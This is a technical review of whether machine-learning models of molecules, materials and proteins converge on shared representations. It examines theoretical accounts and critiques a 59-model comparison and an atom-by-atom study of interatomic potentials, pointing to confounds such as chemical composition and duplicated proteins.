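Suppose butane has two equally common shapes, one of which occurs alongside some molecule $b$ at 3 times the chance rate and the other at one third of it. A model that receives coordinates should learn PMI values of 1.10 and −1.10. A model that receives strings can learn only one value, 0.51, because both shapes have the same string, and that value is wrong for both. Huh and colleagues expect the information shared by two models' inputs to limit how closely the models can agree in such cases. In their test, longer and more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models. The limit should be high for QM9, which has one shape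 per molecule, and much lower for a simulation of moving molecules.

The training goals are a bigger obstacle. Even if MoLFormer's prediction of hidden tokens amounted to learning PMI, it would learn the PMI of atoms and fragments within molecules, and the proof would not cover the similarity of whole molecules. The proof applies even less to interatomic potentials trained by energy regression. Their loss doesn't depend on which structures occur together, so the proof gives no reason to expect a potential's kernel to be a PMI table.

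*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of convergence for models that predict tokens. It uses artificial languages in which each sentence grows from a single hidden symbol. Each symbol expands into two others, giving 16 words after four rounds. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and words lower down, much as a sentence and its translation share a meaning. To predict the next word, the best possible predictor has to work out the upper symbols from the words so far, then go back down through the levels. Its middle steps therefore contain information that the two languages share.

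Small transformers trained on these languages behaved much as predicted. Sentences and their translations had similar neighbours in the middle layers, even when two networks had each seen only one of the languages. The similarity was weaker near the input and output, and it increased with the number of shared levels and the amount of training data. A single network also had to see sentences that mixed the two languages before it placed their shared information along the same directions, which lets a readout trained on one language work on the other. Neighbour scores don't depend on shared directions, so separately trained models can score well without them.

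Doshi and colleagues suggest that two kinds of data could take the place of two languages. SMILES strings and coordinates might share upper levels, such as functional groups (the OH group of alcohols, for example), but encode them differently. That is plausible for a string model and a language model that reads coordinates as text, because both predict tokens, but this reasoning doesn't cover potentials. The theory also assumes a shared hierarchy, so it explains how networks would find common structure but doesn't show that molecular data contain it.

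### A network in which agreement is perfect

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, took a different approach and solved a simple network exactly. Each of its layers only multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of weights:

$$f(x)=M_{\mathrm{out}}\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M_{\mathrm{in}}\,x .$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$. The two outer matrices stay fixed and represent the rest of a larger network. The correct answers are $y=Vx+\varepsilon$, where $V$ is the rule to be learned and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Two such networks can have different depths, widths and outer matrices. They receive different views of the data, $Z_A x$ and $Z_B x$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are any invertible matrices. Both learn to predict the same answers $y$.

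Almost all of the best solutions to this problem arrange their embeddings differently. One layer can stretch the embeddings and the next can undo the stretch, which changes the distances between embeddings but not the network's output. The same is true of multiplying by any invertible matrix, so each network has infinitely many equally accurate arrangements.

The training method determines which solution the network reaches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train networks, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, in steps of finite size. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty on the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly individual examples would still change the weights. The noise $\varepsilon$ keeps this average above zero even at the best solution.

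The mechanism is easiest to see with two trainable layers and no outer matrices. If $h=W_1Zx$ is the embedding, the penalty at a best solution is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\|Zx\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|W_2^{\top}\varepsilon\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 .$$

Smaller embeddings reduce the second term but require a larger $W_2$ to give the same answers, which raises the first term. Only one arrangement of embeddings, apart from rotations, best balances the two terms. The view $Z$ affects this balance only through the number $\mathbb{E}\|Zx\|^2$, which changes the overall scale of the embeddings, so networks with different views end up with the same arrangement. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this holds for every pair of hidden layers, within one network or across two, so CKA would be exactly 1.

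None of the three pressures that Huh and colleagues describe applies here. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler or needs more capacity than another.

The result is also fragile. With infinitely small training steps, the penalty vanishes and the final arrangement depends on the random starting weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours a different arrangement that depends on $Z$. The networks also fail to agree if each one's input contains relevant features that the other's lacks, or if training stops at an inferior solution.

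For molecules, the theorem's most important failure concerns the answers the models are trained to predict. Ziyin and Chuang show that an invertible transformation of the inputs preserves the agreement between models, but that the same kind of transformation applied to the answers breaks it. MoLFormer and a potential have different answers, since MoLFormer predicts tokens and the potential predicts energies. Two potentials trained on the same DFT energies come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. But DFT energies contain little random noise, so a potential's remaining errors mostly depend on the structure, and Ziyin and Chuang note that such errors also break the result. Bangachev and colleagues also object that the theorem's model is too simple, because if all layers hold the same arrangement, the network's depth contributes nothing.

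### What a training loss leaves undetermined

In the October 2026 paper *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues turn the freedom to stretch embeddings into a general argument about what training can fix. Many networks compute their answer as $Wh(x)$, where the encoder produces the embedding $h(x)$ and a final matrix $W$, called a linear head, reads the answer from it. For any invertible matrix $V$,

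$$Wh(x)=(WV^{-1})\,(Vh(x)) .$$

The two sides give the same output for every input, so the loss is the same for $h$ and $Vh$, and more data can't distinguish them. A linear readout can extract the same set of patterns from either.

Shi and colleagues worked this out for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. When they trained it in steps small enough to preserve the starting weights' influence, no pair of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within preset limits, whatever the sample size. When they added weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards. This is compatible with Ziyin and Chuang's finding that weight decay destroys agreement, because the arrangement weight decay selects depends on how the inputs are written. Two runs therefore agree when they use the same inputs, but not when their inputs have been transformed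 differently.

Nearest neighbours are more robust than distances, because mildly stretching a representation often leaves the order of nearby points unchanged. In image networks trained on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. Training in practice evidently constrains representations more than the loss alone does.

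The argument matters for interatomic potentials because predicting energies correctly doesn't require any particular arrangement of molecules in the model's representation space. If two potentials trained on the same energies arrange molecules alike, something besides the loss must have contributed, such as the architecture, the training method or the starting weights.

Changing the loss raises a further problem. Shi and colleagues rank tests of agreement by strength. Agreement on the distances themselves, which the platonic hypothesis claims, is stronger than agreement on the order of all distances. Agreement on neighbours, which the hypothesis's main evidence concerns, is weaker than both. Shi and colleagues argue that studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same models by testing at different strengths, and suggest that this may explain a conflict between two studies of interatomic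 potentials.

They then prove that two contrastive losses can lead to agreement on the order of distances without agreement on their sizes. In their idealised model, if one loss gives a squared distance $D$, the other gives $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a fixed setting of the model. With $t=0.3$, squared distances of 0.5 and 1.0 become about 1.13 and 1.62, so the second is still larger but no longer twice the first. This would produce the pattern that the Aristotelian hypothesis describes.

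However, the convergence is slow. In a simulated world of 256 inputs, training with the two losses on up to 268 million examples never produced the same order of distances among eight test inputs. Training on 17 billion examples produced the same order in 94 of 96 pairs of runs.

The prediction failed in real image networks. After training on 500,000 pictures, networks with different contrastive losses shared on average 31 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 64 to 72 per cent for networks with the same loss. These networks were small and did not meet the conditions of the theorem. Still, the two contrastive losses are far more alike than token prediction and energy regression, so any close agreement between a string model and a potential would need an explanation other than their losses.

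### Agreement through shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues look for that explanation in the inputs. They build on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that an embedding is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input. In their model,

$$f(X)=A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X))+\eta .$$

Here $Z(X)$, which is the same for every model, is a list of zeros and ones showing which attributes the input $X$ has. The other terms vary between models. $M(X)$ weights each attribute ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication), $A$ assigns each attribute a direction, and $\eta$ is noise. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the inner product of two embeddings depends mainly on how many attributes the inputs share.

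Suppose every molecule has four attributes, and models can weight each attribute between 0.8 and 1.1 times an equal share. If we ignore noise and overlap between directions, the possible similarities are as follows.

| Attributes shared | Lowest similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Every model will place a molecule closer to ethanol if it shares three attributes with ethanol than if it shares only one. But the distances can vary a good deal between models, and a molecule that shares two attributes may be closer than one that shares three in some models but not in others. The account therefore predicts that broad neighbourhoods will match across models, while exact distances and fine rankings will differ. This fits the image–text results of Koepke and colleagues and of Gröger and colleagues.

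Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 30 sets of embeddings from text, image and combined models. They estimated the attributes with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a short list of active features. Models usually shared more neighbours when compared by these features than by their original embeddings, especially when one model processed images and the other text. In a separate test, language models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The agreement fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$, as expected if the noise were ordinary sampling error. The pattern held among words of one grammatical type and among words that each model reads as a single token.

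None of these tests involved molecules. For chemistry, the account would predict that models agree best about kinds of molecule that are common in their training data. It also defines $Z(X)$ as the same for all models, which assumes the point most in doubt for chemistry. A string model and a potential might both represent an OH group, but experiments are needed to determine whether the other attributes a string model picks out are useful for a potential, and whether small differences in bond length are useful for a string model.

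## A comparison of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins

Only experiments on real models can show which attributes string models and potentials share. In December 2025, Edamadaka and colleagues compared string models with potentials, and protein sequence models with protein structure models.

### The models

The list is heavily weighted towards interatomic potentials.

| Kind of model | Entries | Families | Main training data |
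|---|---|---|---|
| Interatomic potentials | 34 | Orb, UMA, eSEN, EquiformerV2, MACE, PET-MAD | DFT calculations, mostly on crystals |
| Other molecular models | 4 | MoLFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT, Geom2Vec | Lists of known molecules |
| General language models | 9 | DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, GPT OSS | Text from the internet |
| Protein models | 11 | ESM-2, ESM C, ESM3, ProstT5, ESM-IF1, ProteinMPNN | Protein sequences, structures or both |
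| Random baseline | 1 | | None |

The comparison covers fewer than 59 separate networks. The nine language-model entries come from three networks, each with three kinds of prompt. ESM3 and ProstT5 each appear twice, once with sequences as input and once with structures. Two sizes of MACE also each appear twice with identical parameter counts, apparently because the team took two kinds of embedding from the same network. Without the duplicates and the baseline, about 48 networks remain, and many of them are closely related. Ten entries are versions of EquiformerV2 and nine are versions of Orb V3. These versions differ in size, training data or the way they compute forces.

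Only three entries are specialised string models. MoLFormer and ChemBERTa take SMILES, while ChemGPT takes SELFIES, a similar notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. The paper also lists Geom2Vec with the string models, though it learns from molecular shapes.

### The structures and their embeddings

The team drew 50,000 structures at random from each of five collections.

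| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| QM9 | About 134,000 organic molecules with at most nine atoms besides hydrogen, near their lowest-energy shapes |
| OMol25 | Over 100 million molecular structures, many of them large or distorted, including metal complexes and electrolytes |
| sAlex | A varied sample from about ten million crystals at equilibrium |
| OMat24 | Over 118 million inorganic structures, many pushed far from equilibrium |
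| RCSB Protein Data Bank | Over 200,000 measured structures of proteins and other large biological molecules |

All the claims about strings and coordinates rest on QM9, which lists every molecule in both forms. Most of the potentials were trained on crystals, so QM9's molecules differ from their training data. UMA and MACE-OFF are exceptions because their training data include molecules.

The team used embeddings from each model's last hidden layer, averaged over the atoms where a model had one per atom. The averaging makes a structure's chemical composition a large part of its embedding. Let $\mathbf{m}_Z$ be a model's average embedding for atoms of element $Z$, and let $\mathbf{r}_i$ be the amount by which atom $i$ departs from the average for its element. The embedding of a structure with $N$ atoms is then

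$$\mathbf{z}=\sum_Z c_Z\,\mathbf{m}_Z+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{r}_i ,$$

where $c_Z$ is the fraction of atoms that belong to element $Z$. For ethanol, the fractions are 2/9 carbon, 6/9 hydrogen and 1/9 oxygen in every potential, because every potential receives the elements as input. Dimethyl ether has the same formula but different bonds, so only the second term can tell it apart from ethanol. If the first term dominates, two potentials can agree on which structures are alike without having learned anything similar about bonding.

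*Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) compares two potentials atom by atom. As a control, it first subtracts each element's average embedding, on the grounds that agreement that merely reflects the periodic table is not learned convergence. Edamadaka and colleagues made a similar correction to their potentials' predicted energies, fitting and subtracting the part that depends only on composition, but they describe no such step for the embeddings.

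### Agreement among potentials

The paper shows its CKNNA scores as shades in large grids and gives no values in the text, so readers can see which pairs of models agree more but can tell little about how much they agree. The condensed grids in the main text average over all versions of each model family, which is why some families score below 1 even when compared with themselves.

On both QM9 and OMat24, the potentials are strongly aligned with one another. The most informative exception occurs within a single family. A force is the rate at which the energy falls as an atom moves, so a potential can compute forces by differentiating its predicted energy. Edamadaka and colleagues call such potentials conservative. A direct potential saves time by predicting forces as a separate output, so its forces may not match its predicted energy.

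How a model handles rotation also matters. If a molecule turns, its energy should stay the same and the forces should turn with it. MACE and EquiformerV2 have this property built in. Orb V3 does not, but its conservative versions were trained with a penalty that pushed them towards it. On QM9, these versions are strongly aligned with MACE and EquiformerV2, while the direct versions, which had no such penalty, are only weakly aligned with them.

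The two kinds of Orb V3 each have about 25.5 million parameters, and the team tested both with each of two training datasets. Shared data therefore can't explain why one kind agrees with MACE so much better than the other. The kinds differ in how they compute forces and also in the penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The force calculation and the penalty both express physical laws, which favours the idea that models agree because they capture something about matter. But the engineers knew these laws in advance and imposed them, so the result doesn't show that networks discover them from data.

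### Strings against coordinates

String models also align well with one another on QM9. They align clearly less well with potentials, and the strongest alignment between the two kinds is between the SMILES models and Orb. Edamadaka and colleagues concede that these scores "may seem low" compared with scores between models of the same kind, but note that they exceed the highest scores Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models.

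That comparison is hard to interpret. The best-known figure from the image–text study, 0.16, is a mutual nearest-neighbour score, not a CKNNA score. It also uses neighbourhoods about twenty times coarser, and Shi and colleagues show that such scores depend on this scale. The test was therefore probably harder for the molecular models, although their inputs were better matched.

The paper uses this match to explain why the two kinds of model agree at all, since the bonds in a string largely determine QM9's near-equilibrium shapes. This is a good explanation, but it makes the remaining gap more puzzling. If both inputs carry nearly the same information, missing information can't be the main reason string models and potentials differ. The difference must come largely from what the models learned to predict and which substances they learned from. The string models filled in or continued strings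 for millions of known molecules, while most of the potentials predicted energies and forces for crystals.

Composition could also account for some of the agreement. Averaging over the tokens of `CCO` gives an embedding that is two parts carbon and one part oxygen, much as averaging over atoms does for a potential. QM9's molecules contain at most nine carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine atoms in total, which allows at most 714 combinations. A sample of 50,000 molecules therefore has an average of at least 70 per combination, and far more for the common ones. Suppose two models encoded only the combination and ordered the molecules within it at random. In a group of 1,000 molecules, they would share $25/999$ of their neighbours, or 2.5 per cent. The chance level for the whole sample is 0.05 per cent, so two models could score fifty times the chance level from atom counts alone. Comparing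 only molecules with the same formula would remove this effect.

Similar gaps exist outside chemistry. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares separately trained vision and language models, including recent ones, and finds that models agree much less across the two kinds than within either kind. It also finds that agreement across the two kinds still rises with the language model's ability, provided that the captions are clean and informative. The gap is large even on QM9, whose strings are about as informative as a caption could be.

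### Intrinsic dimension

The estimated intrinsic dimension is about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex and 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25. Within each collection, the estimates vary little across models, which Edamadaka and colleagues see as a sign of shared structure. The estimates are fairly robust, since two methods agreed closely and varying the number of neighbours from 5 to 1,000 made no significant difference.

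The differences between collections reflect how varied their contents are. QM9 and OMol25 both consist mainly of organic molecules, but OMol25 includes much larger ones and more distorted shapes. OMat24 adds distorted crystals to equilibrium structures like those in sAlex. Distortions give structures more ways to differ, so a model needs more directions to describe them.

This also weakens the inference to a shared representation. All the models receive the same structures, and if those structures vary in only about five independent ways, a smooth function of them can't spread its output over more than about five dimensions. Similar dimensions may therefore reflect the collection of structures more than the models. The collection doesn't guarantee them, though, since random embeddings and the general language models had much higher dimensions on QM9 than the models trained on molecules and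 materials. So the specialised models all respond to a small set of differences between molecules, but not necessarily to the same set.

The dimension also depends on the model's design. It is lowest for embeddings that stay the same when a structure is rotated, and higher for embeddings that rotate with it, because these also encode orientation. Models without either property built in have the highest values. Orientation doesn't affect the energy of an isolated molecule, so part of the measured dimension is unrelated to chemistry.

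The team's other global measure, distance correlation, largely follows CKNNA on QM9, so models that agree on neighbours also tend to agree on long distances. If composition caused the agreement, both scores would rise together, because composition affects both short and long distances.

### A family tree of models

To see what shapes these representations, the team borrowed a method from evolutionary biology. They first turned each model's CKNNA scores into a profile. If $C_{ij}$ is the score between models $i$ and $j$, the profile of model $i$ is approximately

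$$R_i(j)=\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{k}C_{ik}} .$$

The distance between two models is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their profiles, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. The neighbour-joining algorithm then builds a tree by repeatedly merging models into branches.

Two models are close together on this tree if they agree with the same other models to the same relative degree. Over half of the entries are potentials, so a model's position depends largely on how it relates to potentials. Neighbour joining produces branches from any table of distances, so the only informative part is which models share a branch.

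According to Edamadaka and colleagues, the tree groups models first by training dataset, then by how they treat rotation, and then by architecture. The clearest example is the pair MACE-MP, trained on crystals, and MACE-OFF, trained on small organic molecules. Their architectures are very similar, but MACE-OFF sits far from nearly all the potentials trained on materials and closer to the string models. The scores on OMat24 show the same order. The eSEN models trained on OMat24 agree more with EquiformerV2 models trained on OMat24 than with an eSEN model trained on MPtrj, another collection of crystals.

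The two training sets in the MACE example differ in the kind of matter, the number of elements and the DFT functional used to compute the energies. The tree can't show which of these differences separates the models. The eSEN comparison is cleaner because both datasets contain inorganic crystals.

The paper's abstract describes models trained on different datasets as having "highly similar representations of small molecules", but the information imbalance results on QM9 conflict with this. The discussion section reports that models trained on the same dataset almost always carry the same information about these molecules, while models trained on different datasets frequently have "orthogonal, non-overlapping" representations. One reason for the conflict may be that information imbalance depends on exact neighbour ranks, which can differ between models even when broader groups match. Either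 way, the QM9 results don't support the claim that models reach the same representation regardless of their training data.

### How protein sequences can teach structure

Among models that take different kinds of input, protein models agree most. Edamadaka and colleagues report that models of protein sequences and models of protein structures align almost twice as strongly as the best pairs of string-based and coordinate-based models for small molecules. They suggest that large sequence models implicitly learn how proteins fold.

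A network can learn which positions in a protein touch without ever receiving a coordinate, and the mechanism is well understood. Suppose that positions 12 and 57 lie far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds, and that they hold amino acids with opposite charges, which attract each other. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 would put two like charges side by side and weaken the fold. Over millions of years, proteins with this mutation tend to survive only if position 57 changes too. In an invented family, half of the members have lysine (positive) at 12 and glutamate (negative) at 57, and the other half have the reverse. A network that ignores position 57 can give the correct amino acid at position 12 a probability of only one half. A network that uses position 57 can predict it with certainty, which lowers the loss on that amino acid by $\log 2$, or about 0.69.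 Training to reduce the loss therefore favors networks that learn which positions touch.

*Nearest neighbor search on embeddings rapidly identifies distant protein relations* (Schütze, Heinzinger and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that networks learn this. Fairly small additional networks can predict local structure, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional fold from the embeddings of single amino acids.

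That evidence concerns information a trained readout can extract from each position, whereas the 59-model study measures which whole proteins are close together after averaging over all positions. *Embedding-based alignment*, which describes a method for comparing distantly related proteins, calls the meaning of distance in this averaged space "still unclear". Ofer, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *ProtSent*, point out that standard training never directly rewards a network for placing related proteins near each other. When they added such a reward to ESM-2's training, the nearest neighbours in its embedding space improved a great deal, but a linear readout trained on the embeddings did worse. A network can evidently contain structural information without arranging proteins by it, and improving the arrangement can make some of that information harder to read out.

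Some of the protein comparisons are also less independent than those for small molecules. ESM3 and ProstT5 learned from both sequences and structures, and each appears on both sides of the comparison. Of the 28 possible pairs of a sequence entry and a structure entry, 18 include at least one of these two networks. The cleanest test would compare only ESM-2 and ESM C with ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN, which gives ten pairs. Even these models share a training task, because the structure models also predict amino acids. The structure models' last layers should therefore contain much of the protein's sequence, and averaging would preserve at least the proportions of amino acids.

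*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares folding models, which predict a protein's structure from its sequence. It finds CKA above 0.8 between the middle layers of ESMFold and OpenFold, whose designs both derive from AlphaFold2. CKA with Boltz-1, whose architecture differs more, is typically 0.5 to 0.8. The paper also describes transplanting representations from one model into another after rotating them to fit as closely as possible. Between ESMFold and OpenFold, this succeeded at best about 17 per cent of the time in one direction and 11 per cent in the other, so a CKA above 0.8 doesn't make two models' representations interchangeable.

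### Do the models agree only about relatives?

Unlike small molecules, proteins have ancestors, and two proteins that share one usually have similar sequences and structures. *Detecting Remote Evolutionary Relationships among Proteins by Large-Scale Semantic Embedding* notes that structures diverge much more slowly than sequences, so relatives often keep the same fold long after their sequences have drifted apart. A sequence model could place relatives together because their sequences are alike, and a structure model because their shapes are alike. The two models would then agree on neighbours even if the sequence model had learned nothing about folding.

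The Protein Data Bank makes this a serious concern, because it contains many versions of the same proteins. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 198,178 protein-only structures at the end of 2024. For the same date, RCSB PDB counts 94,690 distinct sequences in the archive if those at least 95 per cent identical are treated as one, and 73,033 if the threshold is 70 per cent, which roughly separates protein families. Some proteins are far more common than these averages suggest. *Analysis of crystallization data in the Protein Data Bank*, published in 2015, found 460 structures of hen egg lysozyme, and its largest group of related proteins had 2,115 entries. Some proteins are common because they crystallise easily and others because they attract attention as drug targets, according to *Prop3D*, a software platform for machine learning on proteins.

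Edamadaka and colleagues describe their 50,000 proteins as a random sample and don't mention filtering out related proteins. A random sample of that size would be about a quarter of the archive and would include around 110 copies of hen lysozyme, even if none had been added since 2015. With $k=25$, a lysozyme's nearest neighbours could all be other lysozymes.

The effect on the score depends on the number of copies. Suppose two models group structures by protein but order the copies of each protein at random. The expected share of neighbours in common is then as follows.

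| Copies in the sample | Neighbours that are copies | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 of 25 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 25 of 25 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 25 of 25 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 25 of 25 | 0.05 |

Even the lowest of these values is a hundred times the chance level. But large groups also lower the score, because a sequence model gives identical sequences identical embeddings, which can't be used to rank them. Pictures that share a caption had the same effect in the tests by Koepke and colleagues. Copies could therefore have made the protein score too high or too low, depending on the mix of group sizes, which the paper doesn't report. QM9 lists each molecule once, so the statement that proteins align "nearly twice" as strongly compares two collections with very different kinds of neighbours.

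Removing close copies would help, but the remaining proteins could still share ancestors. Schütze and colleagues worked with 14,433 protein domains, parts of proteins that fold on their own, after removing near relatives so that few pairs had more than 20 per cent of their amino acids in common. For each of 10,874 domains, they checked whether the nearest neighbour came from the same superfamily, a group with a common ancestor. With embeddings from ProtT5, a protein language model, the neighbour came from the same superfamily in 70.9 per cent of cases. ESM-1b, the predecessor of ESM-2, reached 68.5 per cent, and a standard method that compares sequences directly reached 40.3 per cent. Using the proportions of amino acids alone gave 4.0 per cent, so composition explains little of this result. In a harder test on very distant relatives, Ofer and colleagues report 40.7 and 43.3 per cent for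 two small versions of ESM-2.

Sequence models do more than match similar strings of letters, since they find relatives that direct comparison misses. But the neighbours they find are still mostly relatives, so a structure model would agree with them on ancestry even in a carefully filtered sample.

Sequence models are much less precise within a protein family. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* (Tule, Foley and Bodén, 2025) compared embeddings with evolutionary trees for 114 protein families. The largest ESM-2 model captured the broad branches well but rarely identified a protein's closest relatives. In the families whose sequences are easiest to align, the five nearest neighbours in the embeddings matched the five nearest on the tree for only 4.6 per cent of proteins. Detailed agreement between sequence and structure models within a family would therefore need an explanation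 beyond the evolutionary tree.

Two changes to the analysis could separate these possibilities. One is to sample a single domain from each of the 5,125 families in the collection used by Schütze and colleagues, so that any remaining agreement would have to come from more distant similarities in fold or sequence. The other is to shuffle proteins only within their families during null calibration. The shuffled scores would then measure how much agreement family membership produces by itself, and any agreement above that would reflect something finer than family membership.

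Agreement based on ancestry wouldn't show that the models have learned the physics of folding, because ancestry is a historical fact about how today's proteins arose. The agreement also might not carry over to artificial proteins such as chignolin, which have no relatives. A representation organised by ancestry would still reflect something real and be useful to biologists.

### From "modest" to "highly aligned"

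The team also presented versions of the study at two workshops, with fewer models and more cautious abstracts. All three versions have the same title, which begins "Universally Converging Representations of Matter".

| Version | Models | Measures | Agreement across kinds of input | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop abstract | 49 | 2 | "modest" for molecules and materials, "strong" for proteins | "some hint" |
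| Other workshop abstract | roughly 50 | 3 | "modest" for molecules and materials, "strong" for proteins | "evidence" of a single, optimal space |
| Full paper | 59 | 4 | "highly aligned" | potentials converge as they improve |

Edamadaka and colleagues describe the work as unfinished in the shortest version, and the added models and measures could have justified a stronger conclusion. The main new argument in the full paper's abstract is that more accurate potentials agree more with the best one. That trend only compares potentials with each other, so it has no bearing on whether agreement between string-based and coordinate-based models is modest or high. In the other workshop abstract, Edamadaka and colleagues already write of a single optimal space, and they also call training data the dominant influence on the models' representations. The full paper keeps that finding for familiar materials.

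"Modest" still describes the string–coordinate results better than "highly aligned" does. The full paper describes those scores as seemingly low compared with the scores within each kind, and they come from a collection whose strings and coordinates are almost interchangeable. "Strong" is fair for the potentials and the proteins, although composition may explain part of the result for potentials, and ancestry part of the result for proteins.

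## Atom-by-atom comparison of interatomic potentials

Averaging over atoms mixes what a potential computes for each atom with the composition of the whole structure. Every potential produces an embedding for every atom, and two potentials given the same crystal receive the same atoms, so researchers can compare the embeddings atom by atom. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) compares seven potentials this way. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study (Kakar, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*). Li and Walsh concluded that the potentials share a geometry. But the study's neighbour scores show almost no agreement between Orb-v3 and MACE, even though Edamadaka and colleagues found conservative Orb-v3 models strongly aligned with MACE.

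### Describing atoms by their similarity to anchors

Three of the seven potentials are MACE models of different sizes, trained on a collection of crystals called MPtrj. The other four are another MACE model, SevenNet, and the conservative and direct versions of Orb-v3, all trained on the much larger OMat24 collection. Unlike Orb-v3, MACE and SevenNet are *equivariant*, meaning that their design guarantees that the forces they predict rotate with the crystal. Li and Walsh ran 27,136 crystals through each model and obtained 282,847 atomic embeddings per model.

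MACE's embeddings have 128 entries and Orb's have 256. To make them comparable, Li and Walsh chose a set of reference atoms, called *anchors*, and described every atom by its similarity to them. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a model's embedding of atom $i$, and $\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_K$ are the same model's embeddings of the $K$ anchors, the new description is

$$\mathbf{z}_i=\big[\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{a}_1),\dots,\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{a}_K)\big],\qquad \cos(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{a})=\frac{\langle\mathbf{e},\mathbf{a}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{a}\|}.$$

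The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The new list has $K$ entries whatever the length of the original embedding.

In an invented example, each of three models represents an atom with two numbers. The anchors are an oxygen, an iron and a chlorine atom, and the atom to describe is a fluorine.

| Atom | Model A | Model B | Model C |
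|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen anchor | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Iron anchor | (0, −2) | (4, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Chlorine anchor | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) | (9, 4) |
| Fluorine | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) | (12, 3) |
| Fluorine's similarity to the three anchors | (0.80, −0.60, 0.96) | (0.80, −0.60, 0.96) | (0.97, −0.24, 0.99) |

Model B's embeddings are model A's rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in size, and the anchors remove both differences. Model C's embeddings are model A's stretched threefold in one direction, and its description of fluorine still differs from model A's. The method therefore doesn't correct for stretching in one direction, which training can leave undetermined.

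The anchors have to be the same physical atoms in every model. Li and Walsh sorted MACE-small's embeddings into about 100 clusters, chose a representative atom from each, and used those same atoms as anchors in the other six models. Two-dimensional maps of the anchor-based descriptions changed little beyond about 100 anchors. Even with three anchors, the transition metals formed a group separate from the halogens and from the oxygen group.

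### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Li and Walsh compared overall geometry using a *Procrustes score*. They rotated one model's cloud of points to fit another's as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect fit. MACE variants scored above 0.86 with one another. They are the easiest case because they share a design and three of them share their training data.

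Neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair, and near zero between Orb-v3 and the equivariant models. This score is stricter than the mutual nearest-neighbour score because it divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct atoms across both lists. If two lists of ten have five atoms in common, the mutual score is 0.5 and this one is 5/15, or 0.33. A score of 0.38 corresponds to roughly 55 per cent of neighbours in common, so the best pairs agree more than it may seem, but a score near zero still means that almost no neighbours are shared.

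The models also represented fine differences between whole materials in different ways. Titanium dioxide can crystallise in several forms, and Li and Walsh compared two of them by averaging the anchor descriptions of their atoms. Each model gave the two forms almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Subtracting one vector from the other shows how the model distinguishes the forms. The other models' difference vectors had similarities of only 0.14 to 0.47 with that of MACE-large. Even the medium and small MACE, trained on the same crystals as MACE-large, reached only 0.46 and 0.40. Li and Walsh attribute this to averaging over atoms, which smooths out small distortions.

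### How much the anchor method could produce by itself

A method that puts all models into the same coordinates might create agreement where none exists. As a control, Li and Walsh applied the same procedure to a network with MACE-small's architecture but random weights. Its map showed no recognisable chemical groups, so the grouping of elements in the other maps must come from training. But this result was judged by eye from a two-dimensional map, and it doesn't establish how high a Procrustes score two untrained networks would get.

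Embeddings from untrained potentials can also hold a lot of chemical information. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* reset Orb-v3 and UMA to random weights and used their embeddings to predict properties of crystals. For density, stiffness and magnetisation, embeddings from the trained versions explained only 3 to 6 percentage points more of the variation than those from the random versions. The inputs already contain the elements and positions of the atoms, and a random network passes on much of that information. Li and Walsh drew all their random weights from a standard normal distribution, which may have scrambled the inputs more than ordinary starting weights would.

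The elements themselves are a more likely source of inflated agreement, as they are for averaged structures. Two models could have a high Procrustes score if they gave all atoms of an element the same embedding, regardless of the atoms' surroundings. In the comparison of Orb-v3 and UMA, CKA between the models' first layers fell from 0.862 to 0.004 when each element's average embedding was subtracted. Orb's initial embedding of an atom depends only on its element, so the subtraction left almost nothing to compare. Li and Walsh do not describe making this correction.

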